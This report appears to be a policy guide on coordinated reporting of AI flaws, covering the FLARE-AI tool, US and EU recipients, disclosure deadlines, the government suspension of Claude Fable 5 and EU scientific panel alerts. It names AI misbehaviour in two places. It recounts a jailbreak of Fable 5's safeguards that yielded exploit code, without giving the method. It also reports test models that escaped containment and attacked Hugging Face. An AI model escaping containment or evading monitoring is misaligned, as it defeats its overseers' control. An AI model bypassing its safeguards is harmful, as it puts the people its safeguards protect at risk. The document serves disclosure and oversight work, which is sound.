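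FLARE-AI, a free tool released in July 2026, is meant to make such reports easier. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) had called for shared reporting systems. In a later survey of 12 systems, the forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only 3 systems allowed anonymous reports. Filling in the forms for a flaw that affected many models might take a scientist a day or more. FLARE-AI's form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The tool produces one report that software can read and suggests who should receive it. By default it stores no copy, because a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

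CERT/CC is one possible recipient. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue the public identification numbers that security staff use to track flaws.

At its launch, the tool was a demonstration (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*), and it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. A scientist who selects a dozen recipients should therefore not assume that all of them have the report. The tool also doesn't format reports for regulators such as the AI Office, so the group would still need to write its own alert.

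### Choosing among public bodies and the press

| Recipient | Speed | Independence from the developer | Power to act | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Days, or no reply at all | None | Can repair or withdraw the model | Depends on its terms, which may also bind the group |
| CERT/CC | Usually weeks | High | Can alert many companies and publish, but not compel | Private until the agreed date |
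| National AI institutes | Days or weeks if testers are free | Fairly high, though they need developers' cooperation | Can repeat the test and advise | Agree it before sending the annex |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No deadline for public reports | High | Can pass reports to other authorities | Strong for reports of critical safety incidents |
| State attorneys general | Months | High | Can demand documents and sue | Agree it before sending the annex |
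| Legislators | Days for a letter, years for a law | High, but political | Can question companies and hold hearings | Weak |
| Press | Hours or weeks | Usually high | None directly | May protect the source, but exists to publish |

National institutes are the best choice when the main doubt is technical. They can read the annex, repeat the test and tell an official with legal powers whether the result holds.

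The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a working portal where anyone can confidentially report a critical safety incident. SB 53 requires the form to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

It is still a poor place to send the group's alert, which does not describe a critical safety incident. The office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. It can forward a report to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies. Its annual summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymised, so a sender may never learn what happened to their report.

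The state's Attorney General is a better recipient because the group is alleging a misleading statement in a system card. Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, for up to $1 million per violation. But the law's exemption from public-records requests does not explicitly cover letters from outsiders to that office, so the group should ask which other exemption applies before it sends the annex.

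No U.S. federal regulator is responsible for receiving such alerts. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Any of them would at least give outsiders a federal office to write to.

Legislators and journalists can get a company's attention quickly, as they did after the leak of Meta's chatbot rules. They should receive only the summary. The fictional alert could sensibly go first to the developer and a national institute, then to the Attorney General two weeks later if the developer has not explained the result, and last to the press. European scientists could also approach the scientific panel, which can issue a qualified alert.

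### How long to wait before going public

Security researchers traditionally gave companies a few months to repair a flaw before publishing, and could tell other affected parties privately in the meantime. CERT/CC's long-standing default is 45 days. These periods suit software that thousands of customers must each update. Developers of closed models often need less time because they can change a filter for all users at once. In June 2026 Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new filter against a bypass of Fable 5.

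Waiting is risky if attackers might find the flaw by themselves. If the chance of that is 1% a day, it reaches 26% after 30 days and 60% after 90. Publishing on the first day raises the chance that attackers know about the flaw to nearly 100%. For most filter failures, a group should therefore wait for the repair before publishing, but set a deadline so that the developer can't delay forever. The fictional group allows 45 days.

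The group should shorten the deadline if criminals are already using the flaw, and could extend it if the developer shows real progress. If the weights are downloadable, no repair will reach existing copies, so a deadline has little purpose. The group should then ask whether publication would help defenders more than attackers.

None of this is a reason to delay a confidential report to a regulator. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI and had still received no proper answer when he wrote about it ten months later. A few working days is long enough to wait for a company to acknowledge a serious danger.

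### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by the night of 12 June nobody could use it. The warning about the model came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards. Amazon was not an ordinary outsider, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but its researchers tested the released version, which was available to any customer.

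Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

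At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. A Commerce Department letter at 5:21 p.m. required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationalities, so it shut out everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

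The evidence was thin for such a drastic step. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in Amazon's tests, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and, in one case, had written code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

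The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses by particular countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered foreigners everywhere. More seriously, a customer who sends a question to Fable 5 never receives its weights or source code, so it is unclear whether anything has been exported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework plausible on its face but doubted that remote use counted as an export. A former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". One company sued on 23 June, a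 week before Commerce backed down.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the order, saying that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious vulnerability and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Another source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". Officials also had some reason for alarm, because Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. The officials could not easily tell in an afternoon whether the bypass was a small gap or a large one.

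Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, thought the response to it was far out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending their own systems need to ask. Anthropic gave her the report and ran the comparison with other models, so neither her assessment nor the comparison is fully independent. But the comparison names the models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it.

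On this evidence, Amazon had shown that a safeguard could fail, but the administration acted as though Amazon had shown uplift. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models in its calls with officials on 12 June, but the officials had little reason to trust a comparison from the company they were about to restrict. They might have taken a comparison more seriously if it had been in the original warning.

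Jassy may not have asked for any particular action, and Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls. A written request for the Commerce Department's own testers at CAISI to repeat the result within a week would have given officials a more proportionate option. The choice of recipient also mattered because the administration had been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic for months. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

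### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores for four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
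- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker find it?

A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, its total score sets a minimum rating, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding would presumably be CJS-0.

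A shared scale would help officials distinguish a gap in a filter from an emergency, but this one counts other companies' AI models among the tools that attackers already have. If every leading model gave the same dangerous help, a jailbreak of any one of them would score zero. California's definition of catastrophic risk avoids this problem because it excludes only information that people can get without a foundation model.

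Under the fourth question, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, while one that is already public gets full marks. That makes sense as a guide to urgency, but a group that stays discreet may get a lower severity grade than if it had posted its finding online. The group can include its own answers to all four questions in the annex, with one comparison against other AI models and another against books and ordinary search, so that the recipient can see how much the grade depends on the choice of comparison.

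## How the European Union handles an alert from its scientific panel

The US government suspended Fable 5 a day after Amazon's chief executive raised concerns with officials. The European Union has a written procedure for scientists' warnings, which includes a vote and a deadline for the regulator's decision. Only the AI Act's scientific panel can start it, by sending the AI Office a qualified alert, so the university group can't start it directly.

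The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most work at universities. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. They include Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's AI panel, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI.

### From a suspicion to a decision

The European Commission set out the procedure in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454.

1. One or more members prepare an alert. They can do this at any time on their own initiative.
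2. If they want more evidence, three members can ask the chair for a hearing with stakeholders, and the chair may have the secretariat organise one. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded.
3. The panel votes. A simple majority of all members has to approve the alert, which means 31 of 60.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface. Besides the facts, the reasons and the developer's point of contact, the alert must include anything else the panel considers relevant, such as information that members gathered themselves.
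5. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. If it decides not to, it closes the alert.

Outside scientists who later find a mistake in their evidence should immediately tell the panel member they dealt with, so that the panel can correct or withdraw the alert.

The two-week deadline runs from the day the AI Office has a complete alert, so requests for more information can push it back. Suppose the alert arrives on 1 March and the AI Office asks for more information on 12 March. If the panel answers on 22 March, the alert is complete that day and the deadline moves to 5 April. The regulation doesn't limit how often the AI Office can ask. It also sets no deadline for the panel's own work, which could easily take longer than the rest of the process.

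### What the AI Office can do

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the developer's technical documents and other information | It needs them to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to help the panel do its work |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it | It has consulted the AI Board, which represents EU governments, and either the information it received was insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk |
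| 93 | Ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step is necessary and appropriate; a request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |

The Commission can use any of these powers without an alert. The European Commission's *Article 92* page does specifically list an alert about a concrete risk as a reason to test a model, but only if the model is already in the systemic-risk class. For other models, the panel may first have to issue an alert on the other legal ground, which concerns classification.

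An official evaluation could establish most of what the university group can't find out about Model M. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to request the model's weights, its source code and the same access the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what evaluators do, so the developer can't learn the test questions from the logs and prepare the model for them. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without the open call it normally uses to find experts.

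Developers have good reason to cooperate. According to the Future of Life Institute, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web noted that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it finds on initial review that the developer has broken the Act. A dangerous ability alone may not be enough. The group can help by pointing to a duty the developer seems to have neglected, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

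The AI Office may not be able to check many alerts at once. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Access to confidential documents

Panel members can use a separate procedure to get a developer's documents before deciding whether to issue an alert. A rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, must make the request with the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 of 60 members. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary.

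The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide whether to grant it, and must consider the developer's trade secrets. If it agrees, it prepares a decision for the Commission to demand the documents. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. The regulation doesn't require reasons when the AI Office closes an alert, although that is the more serious decision.

Only the rapporteur and up to two contributors can read what the developer sends. If the panel votes for an alert based on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 members who approve it will not have seen them. Evidence from outside scientists has an advantage because all 60 members can read it and some can repeat the tests.

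The Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the chair, so a member who starts work on an alert without being asked seems to need the Commission's cooperation before requesting any documents.

### How outside scientists can reach the panel

The regulation gives outsiders no way to submit evidence to the panel, so the simplest approach is to write to a member. The university group can use the biographies and declarations of interest that the Commission publishes to find a member who understands biosecurity and has no connection to Model M's developer or its competitors. Some members do research similar to the group's. For example, Mantas Mazeika, a research scientist at the American AI safety nonprofit CAIS, has joined the panel (CAIS, 2026).

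The group should lead with its trial of biology students, which fits Article 90 best, and add the finding about the filters as support. The member may not be able to tell the group what happens next, because members must keep what they learn through the panel confidential.

A hearing is better for a general question, such as whether virology tests predict what people can do in a laboratory. It is a poor place for hazardous details or for a source who wants to stay anonymous.

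The group should also expect the developer to see some of its evidence. If the Commission moves towards a fine, it must give the developer the documents it cites in its preliminary findings, with confidential parts removed. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file under strict conditions. Anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for such proceedings agrees to this disclosure, so the group should mark the confidential parts before sending anything.

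### Other complaint routes

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office complaint tool | Any person or organisation, but not anonymously | AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Downstream complaint to the Commission | Providers of AI systems built on another company's model | The model developer's duties under Articles 53 to 55, including risk assessment and incident reporting |
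| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a developer or a company that uses AI, anonymously if they wish | Suspected breaches of the Act |
| Complaint to a national market surveillance authority | Anyone who suspects a breach | AI systems, and possibly the models behind them |

The European Commission tells people not to use the complaint tool for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so a complaint from the university group about how Model M's developer assessed the model's risks would be outside the tool's scope.

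The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers those breaches, but complainants have to explain why they qualify. The group could offer its evidence to a company that has built a product on Model M. If that company's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission has to hear the company's views before closing the proceedings without a fine. The regulations don't give panel members the same right after an alert. But the company may be reluctant to complain because its product depends on the developer.

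The Future of Life Institute suggests that complaints to national authorities might be another route. Article 85 of the Act lets anyone complain to them about a suspected breach, and doesn't explicitly require the breach to involve an AI system rather than a model. The authority has to take the complaint into account and can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model's developer. The institute accepts that this reading is untested. The Commission seems to read Article 85 more narrowly, given the limits on its own complaint tool, so the group shouldn't rely on this route alone.

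### The first enforcement cases

In July 2025, MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate possible breaches during the year before its enforcement powers began. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), applications for the panel closed in September 2025. But the Commission did not appoint anyone until 1 June 2026, which left the panel only two months to send alerts before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August.

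By then, the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking incidents. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests addressed security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

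The panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October to discuss loss of control. The same day, Virkkunen said Europe's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Panel members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests. The AI Office asked about breaches of containment, whether the incidents had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

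No public sign of a qualified alert had appeared by early December 2026. The European Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November does not mention one, and describes members as still working out the scope of their first projects. This is weak evidence that the panel had issued no alert, because the regulation doesn't expressly require anyone to publish one.

The panel has therefore influenced an investigation without using its main formal power. Contributing questions is quicker than winning 31 votes, and an outside scientist could suggest one to a member in a short email. But this only works once the Commission has decided to investigate. An alert can raise a danger the Commission has overlooked, and it requires a decision.

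In an open letter described by Uuk, members of the European Parliament and researchers call on the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what developers say about their own models, because the strictest duties depend largely on companies' self-declarations.

### Whether the Act covers models under test

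The information requests also raised a legal problem, because the models that escaped from OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face were being tested. Constantin reports that lawyers say the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Future of Life Institute also says that these rules apply to developers only when they place a model on the EU market.

The European Commission has a reasonable argument for requesting information about a model that was never on sale. According to its *Article 91* page, it can request information needed to assess whether a *developer* is complying, and both OpenAI and Anthropic sell other models in Europe. If a company can't contain one model during a test, that may reveal weaknesses in how it assesses and secures the models it sells. The argument is less convincing as a basis for testing or recalling the unsold model.

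The interim measures might apply a little more broadly, since the Commission can use them to stop a model from going on the market. But that power comes from an implementing regulation, which can't extend the scope of the Act. Outside scientists can still cite what happened in a test as evidence about the developer's safeguards if their alert is about a model that European customers can already buy.

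### Whether 31 votes is too many

A majority vote can separate sound alerts from mistaken ones much more reliably than a single member can. Suppose a sound alert has a 60% chance of persuading each member and a mistaken one has a 40% chance. If all 60 members vote and judge independently, the panel will approve about 92% of sound alerts and fewer than 5% of mistaken ones. A single member with the same judgement would be wrong 40% of the time.

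The panel's members won't judge independently, because they will read the same file and listen to the same colleagues. If most of them rely on three people's account of confidential documents, the vote may add little information to those three opinions.

Low turnout is a bigger problem. The threshold is a majority of all members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If 20 members don't take part, 31 of the other 40 have to approve. With the same 60% chance of persuading each of them, a sound alert would pass only about 2% of the time. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, which gives busy people another reason not to study an alert a colleague started.

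The panel's rules can allow voting by silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. This would help with turnout, but an alert could then pass even if most members had not read it.

The AI Office has only 36 people in its evaluation unit, so it needs the panel to reject weak alerts. But 31 votes is a lot to require for an alert based on suspicion, especially when the alert may only lead to a letter asking the developer for information. A third of the panel can already ask for confidential documents, and the Commission could amend the regulation to apply the same threshold to alerts that seek only information. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, but most would require only some of the AI Office's staff time and a reply from the developer. Tech Policy Press published a related proposal for rapid-response systems that would carry technical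 warnings to political decision-makers.

### How independent the panel is

The Commission controls much of what the panel needs to do its work. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, provide the secretariat. The secretariat manages members' conflicts of interest, and the panel can't adopt its rules of procedure without the secretariat's agreement. The Commission also appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation.

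This arrangement lets AI Office staff who have followed the panel's work act on an alert quickly, but it would be awkward if the panel thought the AI Office itself had ignored a danger. The Commission may also have political reasons to hesitate. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July.

Panel members still have some independence. They can start an alert without permission, and the regulation gives the Commission no veto over the vote. Most also have jobs elsewhere, so they don't depend on the Commission for their income.

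Members may also have ties to developers. The regulation bars them from holding a job or contract with a developer if it could affect their independence. It doesn't specify how to treat a contract held by a member's employer. Gleave's FAR.AI, for example, works for several developers. Excluding everyone with such a connection would deprive the panel of some of the people who know most about testing models. Public declarations of interest are a reasonable compromise if members with a conflict stay out of the relevant votes.

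Secrecy seems a more serious weakness than the shared secretariat. The Commission has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but it is unclear whether this duty covers alerts. The AI Office could close an alert without the public knowing it existed. A short public notice of each alert, with the reasons for closing it but no hazardous details, would make warnings harder to dismiss quietly and help outside scientists learn what evidence had been missing.
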